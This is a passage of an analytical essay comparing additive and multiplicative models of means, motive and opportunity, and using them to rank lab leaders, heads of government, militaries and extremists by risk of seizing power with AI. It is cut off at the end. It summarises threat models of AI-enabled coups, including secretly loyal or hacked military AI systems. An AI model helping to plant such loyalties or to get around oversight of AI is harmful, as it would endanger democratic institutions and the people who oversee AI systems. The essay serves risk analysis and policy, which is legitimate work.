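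Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that adding the interaction between ability and motivation raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only from 0.56 to 0.58. They attributed 60.1% of the explained variation to ability, 30.5% to motivation and 9.4% to the interaction. Those figures also cover training courses and laboratory tasks. In the 19 samples of people doing their actual jobs, the interaction's share was 17.0%, against 2.3% in the laboratory. The researchers had expected the share to be larger in the laboratory, because experimenters can create a wider range of motivation than an employer would tolerate.

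Researchers also tested whether ability improves performance more when people are more motivated. Ability one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) was associated with performance 0.22 standard deviations higher among less motivated people, 0.24 at average motivation and 0.25 among the more motivated. In 23 of 67 separate analyses, ability made noticeably more difference to performance as motivation rose. It made noticeably less difference in 17, and the effect hardly changed in the other 27.

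Van Iddekinge and colleagues conclude that employers should let a high score on one factor make up for a low score on the other. They suggest adding the scores and setting a minimum for the total, instead of first screening on each factor.

*Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance* (Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson, 1998) had reached a similar result using personality in place of motivation. Three earlier papers had reported that multiplying might improve predictions. Sackett and colleagues looked for interactions between ability and personality in four databases and found them no more often than chance would produce.

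### A product that looks like a sum

Vancouver, Carlson, Dhanani and Colton objected in 2021 that moderated regression can't show that effects are additive. In their example, two actors in front of a barbell will lift nothing if they are busy with video games, however strong they are, or if they are paralysed, however motivated they are.

They also simulated 1,000 cases with two independent scores, each averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and set the outcome equal to the product of the two. A weighted sum of the scores still explained 98% of the variation in the outcome.

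Some algebra explains why. Write each score as 0.5 plus a deviation, x or z. The product is then

(0.5 + x)(0.5 + z) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.5z + xz

The two middle terms are additive, so xz is the only interaction term. It is small because it multiplies two small deviations. A typical deviation is 0.1, so a typical xz is about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for each of the middle terms. A finding that additive effects make up 91% of the explained variation is therefore compatible with ability and motivation multiplying.

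Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues argue in reply that the simulation used the wrong outcome (*Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, 2021). They define the interaction as only the part of the product that a sum cannot predict. When they simulated an outcome made of that part alone, moderated regression correctly gave the interaction 100% of the credit.

The statistics are right, but the definition changes the question. In the simulation, the part that a sum can't predict is essentially xz, the product of the two factors' deviations from average. If performance were equal to xz, someone well below average on both factors would do as well as someone equally far above average, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. People who describe performance as ability times motivation don't mean that. Vancouver and colleagues were right that the size of the additive share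 can't be used to tell which rule produced the data.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues make a better argument in their reanalysis by using a test that Vancouver's team had recommended, which looks only at whether the interaction coefficient, b₃, differs reliably from zero. They applied it to 69 combinations of measures from the earlier data. The interaction was statistically significant in 7, and 5 of those were in the direction the theory predicts. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 69 tests.

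Most of the samples, however, were too small to settle the matter. The average study had 215 people, and a sum typically explained about 10% of the variation in performance. A product like the one in the simulation would raise that by only 0.2 percentage points, and a study would need about 3,500 people to have a good chance of detecting the change. One study was large enough, with 9,396 military trainees, but it also found no significant interaction.

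The near-constant value of ability is harder to reconcile with a product. If performance were ability times motivation, the value of ability would rise in proportion to motivation. With the spread of scores in the simulation, a value of 0.24 at average motivation would fall to 0.19 among less motivated people and rise to 0.29 among more motivated people. The real figures were 0.22 and 0.25. A pure product would fit them only if motivation varied very little, with a standard deviation of about 6% of its average, or if errors in measuring motivation had hidden much of the variation.

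The scale used to rate performance could also make a multiplicative relationship look additive. If supervisors give one more point each time an employee's output doubles, their ratings are logarithms of output, and logarithms turn products into sums. Output could depend on ability times motivation while the ratings added the effects of the two. An analyst who asks experts to rate coup risk from 1 to 10 could have the same problem, because experts may well treat each step as a multiple of the one before.

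### Three factors and a bottleneck

Researchers who study organisations often add opportunity to ability and motivation, which makes their models more like means, motive and opportunity. Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian, in *How motivation, opportunity, and ability drive knowledge sharing* (2008), studied whether employees share knowledge with colleagues. They proposed that the scarcest of the three factors determines how much people share, much as in the minimum rule, and this model fitted their data better than the multiplicative one. According to a research brief in *Academy of Management Perspectives* (2008), it also fitted better than a plain sum and a combination of all three models.

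Siemsen and colleagues measured opportunity by whether employees had time. When they had too little, neither motivation nor ability affected how much knowledge they shared. Among the studies of work described here, this result comes closest to showing that one factor can veto the others, and that factor, opportunity, is the one people control least.

In a later comparison, a different rule did best. *Teams and Project Performance* (Dasí, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) examined 285 projects at InterCement, a Brazilian cement company, where teams look for ways to cut costs or make products more sustainable. The study measured performance by the money each project gained for the company, ability by the share of team members with a degree, motivation by attendance at project meetings, and opportunity by the share of members who were managers.

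| Model | What it allows | Variation explained, all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each factor has its own fixed effect | Less than 11% |
| Constraining factor | Effects can change depending on which factor is lowest | 11% |
| Multiplicative | The sum, plus the product of each pair | 14% |

On complex projects, the multiplicative model explained 40% of the variation, after adjusting for the better fit that extra terms produce by chance, and motivation increased the benefit of both ability and opportunity. On simple projects, no model was clearly best, but ability seemed to act as a bottleneck. Its effect was 0.15 in the additive model and 0.36 in the constraining-factor model when ability was the lowest of the three factors.

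If these results carry over, they slightly favour multiplying, because seizing control of a state looks more like a complex project than a simple one. But in the model that Dasí and colleagues call multiplicative, lacking one factor does not reduce the total to zero. They measured each factor by its distance from the average project, so a score of zero means average. They also kept the plain sum in the formula and left out the product of all three factors. The model's success shows that the factors reinforced one another, but not that each was necessary.

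The raw measures contained real zeros. Managers made up an average of only 3% of team members, and teams averaged between six and seven people, so most teams probably had no manager at all. Yet every team in the sample completed its project. Teams without a manager evidently still had some opportunity, because they could get support in other ways. An analyst would make the same mistake by scoring a general's opportunity as zero because the general has no seat in the cabinet.

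Reinholt, Pedersen and Foss (2011) also found that the factors reinforce one another, in a study of 705 employees of a consultancy. Employees gave and received the most knowledge when they had a central place in the firm's network and were both motivated and able to share. This supports an interaction but doesn't show what happens when someone lacks one factor entirely.

### Capable and willing states

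A dispute between states is closer to a coup than a cement project is, because somebody has to decide to take a serious risk. Political scientists usually predict such yes-or-no events with a logit model, which adds up weighted scores and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

L(total) = 1/(1 + e^(−total))

An ordinary logit is a compensatory rule. If capability has a positive weight, a high enough capability score brings the probability of a dispute close to 1, however unwilling the state is.

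Braumoeller (2003), in *Causal Complexity and the Study of Politics*, developed an alternative called Boolean logit. For a theory in which states must be both capable and willing, the model has two curves instead of one:

P(dispute) = L(capability total) × L(willingness total)

Nobody observes directly whether a state was capable or willing, so the researcher chooses which facts count toward each. The computer then finds the weights that best fit the record of which disputes began. The method can also combine conditions with "or", so a researcher can model several routes to willingness, as the theory of opportunity and willingness requires.

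In an invented example, a change in the military balance raises a state's chance of being capable from 0.1 to 0.9. If its chance of being willing is 0.8, the probability of a dispute rises from 8% to 72%. If its chance of being willing is only 0.02, the probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, and it can never exceed 2%. The odds of a dispute grow about 30-fold in the first case and 9-fold in the second. An ordinary logit without an interaction term applies the same multiple to both, so it misstates the effect of capability in at least one of them.

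Braumoeller applied the method to a puzzle about deterrence. Theory and case studies agreed on how capabilities and willingness lead states to start disputes, but statistical studies gave different results. Braumoeller argues that the theory needs a model in which causes combine, which standard statistical methods had not expressed, and that using such a model can explain the disagreement.

Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, argue that an ordinary logit gives biased results when each side anticipates the other, much as if the researcher had left out an important variable. They therefore used their theoretical model of how a defender deters an attack on an ally as their statistical model too. A weak result for motive in a standard regression is thus poor evidence that motive doesn't matter.

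One weakness of Boolean logit is that the researcher has to decide whether a variable counts towards means, motive or both. An army build-up, for example, makes a state more capable but may also be a sign that it wants to fight. The basic model also treats means and motive as independent, so it leaves out the ways greater means strengthen motive.

Other work on conflict supports combining the factors but doesn't test a precise formula. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that power alone can't explain war, because war is costly and states need a motive to fight. Theories that give every state the same motive can't explain why equally powerful states behave differently.

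Acquiring nuclear weapons is a more deliberate and much rarer act. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro argue from historical cases that a state gets the bomb only when it has both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. It has an opportunity if its own conventional forces, or an ally's protection, can deter others from attacking before the bomb is ready. Needing both would explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

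An ally's protection makes it safer for a state to build a bomb but removes much of its reason to want one. If Debs and Monteiro are right, opportunity and willingness will often be negatively related among protected states, and multiplying average opportunity by average willingness would make proliferation look more likely than it is.

Other scholars put more weight on supply. They find that states with foreign help or strong domestic industry are more likely to build the bomb, and think these factors explain the differences between countries better than motive does. Both views are compatible with multiplying means by motive. If many states want a bomb and few can make one, ability will account for most of the differences, even though a state that doesn't want a bomb would never build one.

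### Near-zero scores in the samples

The studies of work provide little evidence about vetoes because their samples contain hardly anyone with a near-zero score. Van Iddekinge and colleagues make this point when they dismiss the barbell example. Employers don't hire people with no physical ability for heavy work, and employees with no motivation tend to quit or get fired. But quitting and getting fired are how the veto works in a company, so the people who would show its effect are already gone by the time researchers hand out their questionnaires.

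The table uses the algebra from the simulation. In each row, the outcome is exactly the product of two independent factors with the same spread of scores. The last column gives the share of the variation in the outcome that even the best weighted sum would miss.

| Scores on each factor | Share that a sum misses |
|---|---|
| Average 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 2% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 2% |
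| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 14% |
| 0.01 for nine people in ten, 0.5 for the tenth | 76% |

A sum works very well in the first two rows and very badly in the last, even though the rule is the same in every row. A company's staff probably resemble the first two rows. The people who could seize power may be closer to the last, at least on motive, since most generals and chief executives presumably have almost no wish to overthrow the government. The 91% figure is therefore little reason for an analyst to let enormous means make up for a near-zero motive. It is more relevant when comparing actors with middling scores on everything, but adding and multiplying will usually give the same ranking in those cases anyway.

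The outcomes also differ. Job performance comes in degrees, and an unenthusiastic accountant still completes some accounts, partly because the salary supplies a motive. Seizing power is a deliberate act that either happens or doesn't, and a general who doesn't want to do it won't carry out part of a coup. The research on disputes and nuclear weapons is therefore a better guide, although it concerns governments acting abroad and doesn't measure one person's ambition.

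Poor measurement makes interactions hard to detect in any of these fields. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than error. When two factors are independent and expressed as distances from their averages, the reliability of their interaction term is the product of their reliabilities. If ability has a reliability of 0.8 and motivation 0.7, the interaction term has a reliability of only 0.56. Van Iddekinge and colleagues corrected for this and the interaction's share barely changed, so measurement error of this kind probably doesn't explain their result. The problem would be much worse in a study of coups. If analysts' scores had a reliability of 0.3 for motive and 0.8 for means, the interaction term would have a reliability of 0.24.

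Such unreliable scores weaken the veto that a zero score carries, even if the true factors multiply. Suppose the actors' average motive is 0.2 and the reliability of the scores is 0.3. The best estimate of an actor's motive is then the average plus 30% of the difference between the actor's score and the average. An actor who scores 0 has an expected motive of 0.14, and one who scores 0.5 has an expected motive of 0.29. If their means and opportunity are equal, the first actor is about half as likely to seize power as the second, but multiplying the raw scores would rule the first actor out completely.

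## Ranking lab leaders, heads of government and militaries under each rule

Who comes first in the example ranking below depends on the rule. The scores are invented, run from 0 to 1, and describe four roles in general, not the people who hold them now. A lab leader is the chief executive of a company that builds frontier AI, and a military command is the group of senior officers who control a country's armed forces.

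| Role | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.15 |
| Military command | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| Head of government | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Small extremist group | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The scores follow a common picture of each role. The lab leader controls the most capable AI but probably doesn't want to run a country. The head of government has spent a career seeking power and can give orders to the army, but has to act through people who may refuse. Senior officers have the weapons, and few outsiders see what they do, but in a stable democracy hardly any of them want to rule. The extremists badly want to take over but have almost no means of doing so.

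These numbers are only for comparing the roles. If they were the conditional probabilities in the chain rule, the head of government would have a one in eight chance of seizing power, which is far too high for an established democracy.

The average ranks the lab leader first and the head of government third. The product puts the head of government first, with 1.75 times the lab leader's score and more than four times the military's. The minimum gives the same order as the product. The extremist group comes last under all three rules, but it scores almost three quarters as much as the lab leader under the average and only about a nineteenth as much under the product.

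### How much motive would change the order

The break-even motive is the motive score at which one actor overtakes another, with all other scores held fixed. When scores are multiplied, it equals the rival's total divided by the product of the actor's means and opportunity. The lab leader overtakes the head of government at a motive score of 0.125/(0.95 × 0.50), or about 0.26.

| Role | Motive now | Break-even under the product | Break-even under the average |
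|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Military command | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Small extremist group | 0.95 | None | None |

Under the average, officers with no wish to rule would tie with a head of government who has a motive of 0.50. That is hard to defend if the ranking is about who will seize power. The extremists can't catch up under either rule, because even a perfect motive score leaves them with a product of 0.004.

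The product rule is also sensitive to small errors in motive. Raising the lab leader's score from 0.15 to 0.26 would put them first, and few people can tell those scores apart in a chief executive they have never met. The military's rank is less sensitive, since its motive would have to more than quadruple to change it.

In the power mean, ρ sets how far a high score can make up for a low one, so varying ρ shows how heavily a low score must count against an actor to change the ranking. The lab leader and the head of government swap places at a ρ of about 0.70, and the military and the head of government do so at about 0.89.

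| ρ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 to 1 | Lab leader | Military command | Head of government |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | Lab leader | Head of government | Military command |
| Below 0.70 | Head of government | Lab leader | Military command |

The lab leader ranks above the military at every setting in the table. An analyst who has decided what value two equal scores would need to match a pair of 0.8 and 0.2 can use that value to find the right row. If it is above about 0.47, the lab leader ranks first, and if it is lower, the head of government does. A plain average gives 0.50, so a mild penalty for uneven scores is enough to put the head of government first.

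### Lab leaders

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent case of exclusive access. In April 2026 Anthropic held it back from general release because people could have used it for cyberattacks, and instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

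Forethought's account of how someone could stage a coup with military AI supports a high score for lab leaders on means. It describes four routes: a leader could have the systems built to obey them personally, or someone could give the systems secret loyalties, hack them, or secretly build a separate force. A lab leader needs no official position for the last three. A model that finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them would help most with hacking, and Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the slow part of security work.

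Glasswing also supports a fairly high score for opportunity, because Anthropic set the conditions for joining. In April 2025 Forethought noted that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that companies were already using models internally for months before release. A chief executive could therefore have a much better system than outsiders realised.

Other facts about the programme support lower scores. By June about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, and once they patch a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including the company that made the model. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. A lead that short would help a lab leader only if a chance to use it came up in that time.

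Later figures are mixed on how far ahead Anthropic is. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model, which the company still offers only to vetted organisations. Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit some risky uses. On one programming test it scores 69.9%, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini beats it at automating business tasks. Its lead is larger on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, where it scores 41.3% against 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Such leads may be very valuable commercially without being enough to overpower a state.

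The means score also depends on how far ahead the analyst is looking. Rose Hadshar said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI never improved beyond its current level. She expects trouble once AI can do most human work, so a score of 0.95 suits that future better than 2026.

There is less evidence about motive, and people read it in opposite ways. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. A month earlier its chief executive had published an essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies. Giving up government business to keep those limits suggests that the company doesn't want to help anyone take over a country. But this is only one company, and someone who wanted power might say the same things in public.

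The government saw the refusal as a private company trying to control military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. On that view, the lab leader overruled an elected government by refusing. The refusal still isn't evidence of a wish to rule, because suppliers in many industries refuse some kinds of work. The motive score could reasonably stay at 0.15 and be treated as very uncertain.

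### Heads of government

The same dispute shows more of what a government can do to a lab. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Anthropic's leaders and gave them three days to accept all lawful uses of their models. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the limits.

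After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and the company told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in business. Hegseth is a civilian who answers to the president, so this evidence counts towards the head of government's score, not the military command's.

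In June the government went further and told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). About two weeks later the Commerce Secretary cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026).

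These events are good evidence that a government can stop a lab from selling its models. They are weaker evidence that a head of government could use a lab's models to take power, because closing a service is much easier than making a company's engineers run it for the government. The June order may have made access more exclusive for a while, since customers lost the models but nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic had to give up its own copies. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is more relevant to a coup, because it was a threat to make the company serve the government.

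By the end of November the state had some of this access itself. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence. This is a small reason to raise the score for means, though it gives a president far less than sole use of the model.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process. The judge, Rita Lin, found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She noted that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic just after calling the company a security risk.

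On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by 2 to 1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking the view that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. The two designations rest on different laws, so the September ruling did not cancel the August ruling.

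On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported on 24 June that the government was also facing a lawsuit over the June order.

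The judges' reasons matter as much to the opportunity score as who won. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. An analyst could reasonably score opportunity higher in wartime, when judges are more likely to defer to the executive. The August ruling supports a lower score. So do the November 2026 elections, because a government that can lose an election and admit why still faces an important check. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the president and vice-president both acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to their party's losses.

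This leaves the motive score unsettled. Judge Lin's finding, if it stands, is a reason to score motive higher because it shows officials willing to break the law to punish a critic. But the appeals majority accepted that the Pentagon had a military reason for its decision, which supports leaving the score unchanged. Governments also want to control the supply of a useful technology much more often than they want to abolish elections.

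### Military commands

Armed forces already use AI on a large scale. The US military's Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, analyses data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, it helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March.

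A command that can plan strikes this fast needs fewer planners, so a plotter would have fewer people to win over, which is a reason to give a higher score for means. But Maven suggests targets, and people still approve the strikes. The coups that worry Forethought most involve fully autonomous weapons replacing soldiers across much of a military, and Maven hasn't done that.

The war also shows that a military can hit its targets without taking control. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in late November. Officers planning a coup at home would have an easier task in some ways, because they would already be in the capital, but they would still have to govern afterwards.

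The record on oversight is more worrying. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. If the same were true in a coup, soldiers would have little time to notice that an order was illegal and refuse it. This supports a high opportunity score.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear how much AI contributed. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The nine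 months without published findings matter more for the ranking than the cause of the strike, because they suggest that the military can keep outsiders waiting a long time for answers. But secrecy about a strike abroad is only indirect evidence about a coup, which would be hard to hide once it began.

The Maven evidence doesn't show that any officer wants to rule. Forethought observes that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation discourages even an officer who might be tempted, since he would risk moving first and finding that no one follows. When former service secretaries and retired senior officers objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, they filed a brief in court. Retired officers command no troops, so this is only weak evidence about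 those still serving, but it fits a military culture that respects the law.

The military's score of 0.05 therefore seems reasonable for the United States. It would be too low for a country whose army had recently removed a government. At 0.22, the military would overtake the head of government when the scores are multiplied.

### Small extremist groups

Extremist groups have the most to gain from the spread of powerful models. Anthropic warned in June that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos Preview without safeguards against misuse. If such models raised the group's means fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, its product would also rise fivefold, to 0.019. It would still rank below the military, and would need means of about 0.15 to match it.

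Cyber tools are also better for causing damage than for taking control. A group that shut down a country's power grid might kill many people without coming any closer to governing it. A list of actors who could cause mass harm might put the extremists near the top, whichever rule it used.

### Rescoring the lab leader

Of the original scores, the lab leader's 0.95 for means fits the 2026 evidence least well. Rivals have models of similar ability, and no lab has an army. The California court also found it undisputed that Anthropic has no hidden way into its models once the military has installed them. Its limits on military use were contractual, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military was using the model. An analyst might therefore cut means to 0.70. The June order, which led the company to shut off its best models for every customer, is a reason to cut opportunity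 too, from 0.50 to 0.35. Motive stays at 0.15.

| Lab leader | Average | Rank by average | Product | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.53 | First | 0.071 | Second |
| Rescored | 0.40 | Third | 0.037 | Second |

The product falls by almost half, but the lab leader stays in second place. Under the average, the lab leader drops from first to third, barely ahead of the extremists at 0.39, and the military command takes first place without any new information about it. The top three averages started within 0.04 of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them. This may surprise people who choose an average because one bad score can't move it far.

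The motive score at which a lab leader is as dangerous as the head of government under the product rises from 0.26 to 0.51. At that score, the lab leader wants power about as much as the head of government does.

Some of what the lab leader loses may go to the head of government, because an order that limits a company also shows what the state can do. If the analyst raises the head of government's means from 0.50 to 0.65 because of the order, that role's average becomes 0.55 and its product 0.16, and both rules rank it first. An analyst who thinks that cutting off a lab does little to help a president take power would leave the score at 0.50, and the two rules would still produce different rankings.

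### What a policymaker would do first

On the original scores, a policymaker who ranked by the average would start with the AI companies, while one who ranked by the product would start with the head of government. Forethought's proposals for the companies include auditing models for secret loyalties, designing security that holds even against senior executives, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. For the head of government, Forethought suggests that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and that the legislature should have its own technical experts.

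The rules can also disagree about which factor to reduce. Under a weighted sum, the best measure is the one with the largest value of

weight × reduction in the score ÷ effort

When means, motive and opportunity are multiplied, cutting one factor lowers the product by the same proportion. The best target is therefore the factor that is easiest to bring near zero, even if another could be cut by a larger absolute amount.

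Suppose two measures aimed at the lab leader take equal effort. One limits how much computing power a company may control, which cuts means from 0.95 to 0.45. The other has outside inspectors read the logs of how executives use the company's models, which cuts opportunity from 0.50 to 0.10.

| Measure | Cut in score | Average afterwards | Product afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0.53 | 0.071 |
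| Computing limit | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.034 |
| Inspectors | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.014 |

The computing limit is the better choice under the average, but the inspectors are better under the product. If opportunity had more than 1.25 times the weight of means, the inspectors would be better under the average too.

Motive is the lab leader's lowest score, at 0.15, and cutting it by 0.10 would reduce the product by two thirds. But motive is the factor a government can do least about. Harsher penalties might deter some people, and boards can try to appoint executives who don't want to rule, but neither is likely to bring anyone's motive reliably close to zero. The minimum rule is the least practical guide here, because inspections would not lower the leader's overall score unless they brought opportunity below 0.15.

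The head of government scores the same on all three factors, so under either rule the policymaker should reduce whichever is easiest to reduce, probably opportunity. Motive depends on whom voters choose, and means are hard to cut because most countries want their leaders to have an army. But legislatures can change who has to approve an order and who can inspect the systems that carry it out.

The rules differ most sharply over moving power from labs to the state. Suppose a government takes over much of a company's AI. The lab leader's means fall by 0.40, to 0.55, and the head of government's rise by 0.40, to 0.90. The two averages still add up to 1.03, so the change looks neutral under averaging. But the sum of the two products rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The head of government's motive and opportunity are both 0.50, so each unit of means adds 0.25 to that product, compared with only 0.075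 for the lab leader's.

The choice between adding and multiplying also affects how one might judge the rulings on Anthropic. An analyst who adds the original scores could welcome the September ruling because it strengthens a check on the top-ranked role. One who multiplies them would probably be more worried by that ruling and see the August ruling as the more useful protection. Either judgment would be incomplete on its own, because a ruling about suppliers affects much more than the risk of a coup.

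Technical limits on how the military can use AI raise a similar problem. Forethought favours terms of service that software enforces, because a leader can't remove them alone. The limits in Anthropic's contract were not enforced by software, so they depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them. Enforceable limits would reduce the head of government's opportunity, but they could also give a lab leader some control over the country's weapons. Hegseth made a similar objection when he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. One way to reduce both risks is for the legislature to write the limits and for independent inspectors to check them, so that neither the company nor the president can change them alone.

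Buying military AI from several independent suppliers also helps against both lab leaders and heads of government. A lab leader who had built secret loyalties into one company's systems would control only part of the force, and a president who wanted every system to put presidential orders first would need several companies to agree.

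## Checking whether the ranking holds

In the invented example, multiplying the scores put the head of government first, averaging them put the same role third, and rescoring just one role reordered the top three. Five checks show how far to trust a ranking like this. Their order matters because the early checks can change the scores that the later ones use.

### Evidence behind the near-zero scores

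The analyst should write down the observation that supports each score below about 0.1. If no observation supports a score, the analyst should replace it with the weighted average described earlier.

Suppose an actor's motive is either negligible (0.01) or strong (0.9), and an analyst is 90% sure that it is negligible. The analyst should enter the expected value, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.10, which is about ten times the value for a negligible motive.

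| Confidence that motive is negligible | Average motive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.099 |
| 95% | 0.055 |
| 99% | 0.019 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 |

An average can therefore be close to zero only if we are nearly certain. In the example, the military command's 0.05 implies slightly more than 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, its product would double to 0.055, but it would still rank third, behind the lab leader at 0.071.

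Moving from 90% to 99% confidence that someone lacks the motive takes an observation 11 times as likely from a person without it as from a person with it. A lack of outward signs is usually much weaker evidence. In the earlier example of office-holders who mostly hide their ambition, it was only 1.2 times as likely from those without the motive. Giving up an office that one could have kept is much better evidence, since few people who wanted lasting power would do it.

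The rarity of coups in mature democracies also supports a low score, but it says less about officers who could command an automated force.

A run of correct forecasts is also weak support, because someone who predicts "no coup" every year in a stable country will be right until a coup happens. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military programme for predicting political crises. Simple models that relied mostly on what had happened in the previous period came close to the programme's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, but their design meant that they missed every new outbreak of conflict.

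Leaving a doubtful score blank doesn't help, because the formula still implies a value for it. The Global Innovation Index leaves missing data blank and averages the rest. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, note that this is equivalent to replacing each missing value with the average of the others. If an analyst left the military command's motive blank, averaging its means and opportunity would in effect give it a motive of 0.75, while multiplying them would in effect give it a motive of 1.

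### A fixed period

Scores for different actors are comparable only if they cover the same period, and a longer period brings in people who don't hold the office yet. Suppose each successive holder of an office has a 2% chance of being someone who would seek such power. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of ten holders would is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

A score of 0.02 may suit a watch list for the current term, but it would badly mislead someone drafting a constitution. Ten American presidents serving one or two full terms each would cover 40 to 80 years.

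Independence could fail here because the same parties, boards or voters choose each holder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the selection process favours such people. If it does, each holder has a 20% chance of being one, and otherwise none of them is. Each holder's chance is still 2% on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten is such a person falls to 9%.

Means can go out of date even faster. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every big leap in capability will raise the question of who should have access, and that for now whichever lab gets there first decides. A means score for "the leading lab" may therefore apply to a different company within a year. The analyst should date each score and revisit it whenever a much stronger model appears.

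The event needs as precise a definition as the period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, an American order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, but it didn't count because the company had already released them. If a ranking leaves "seizing power" vague, people will dispute whether an event like this counts and have no rule to settle it.

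### One actor or a whole class

Five lab leaders who each have a 0.07 chance of seizing power may together be more dangerous than one head of government at 0.125. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

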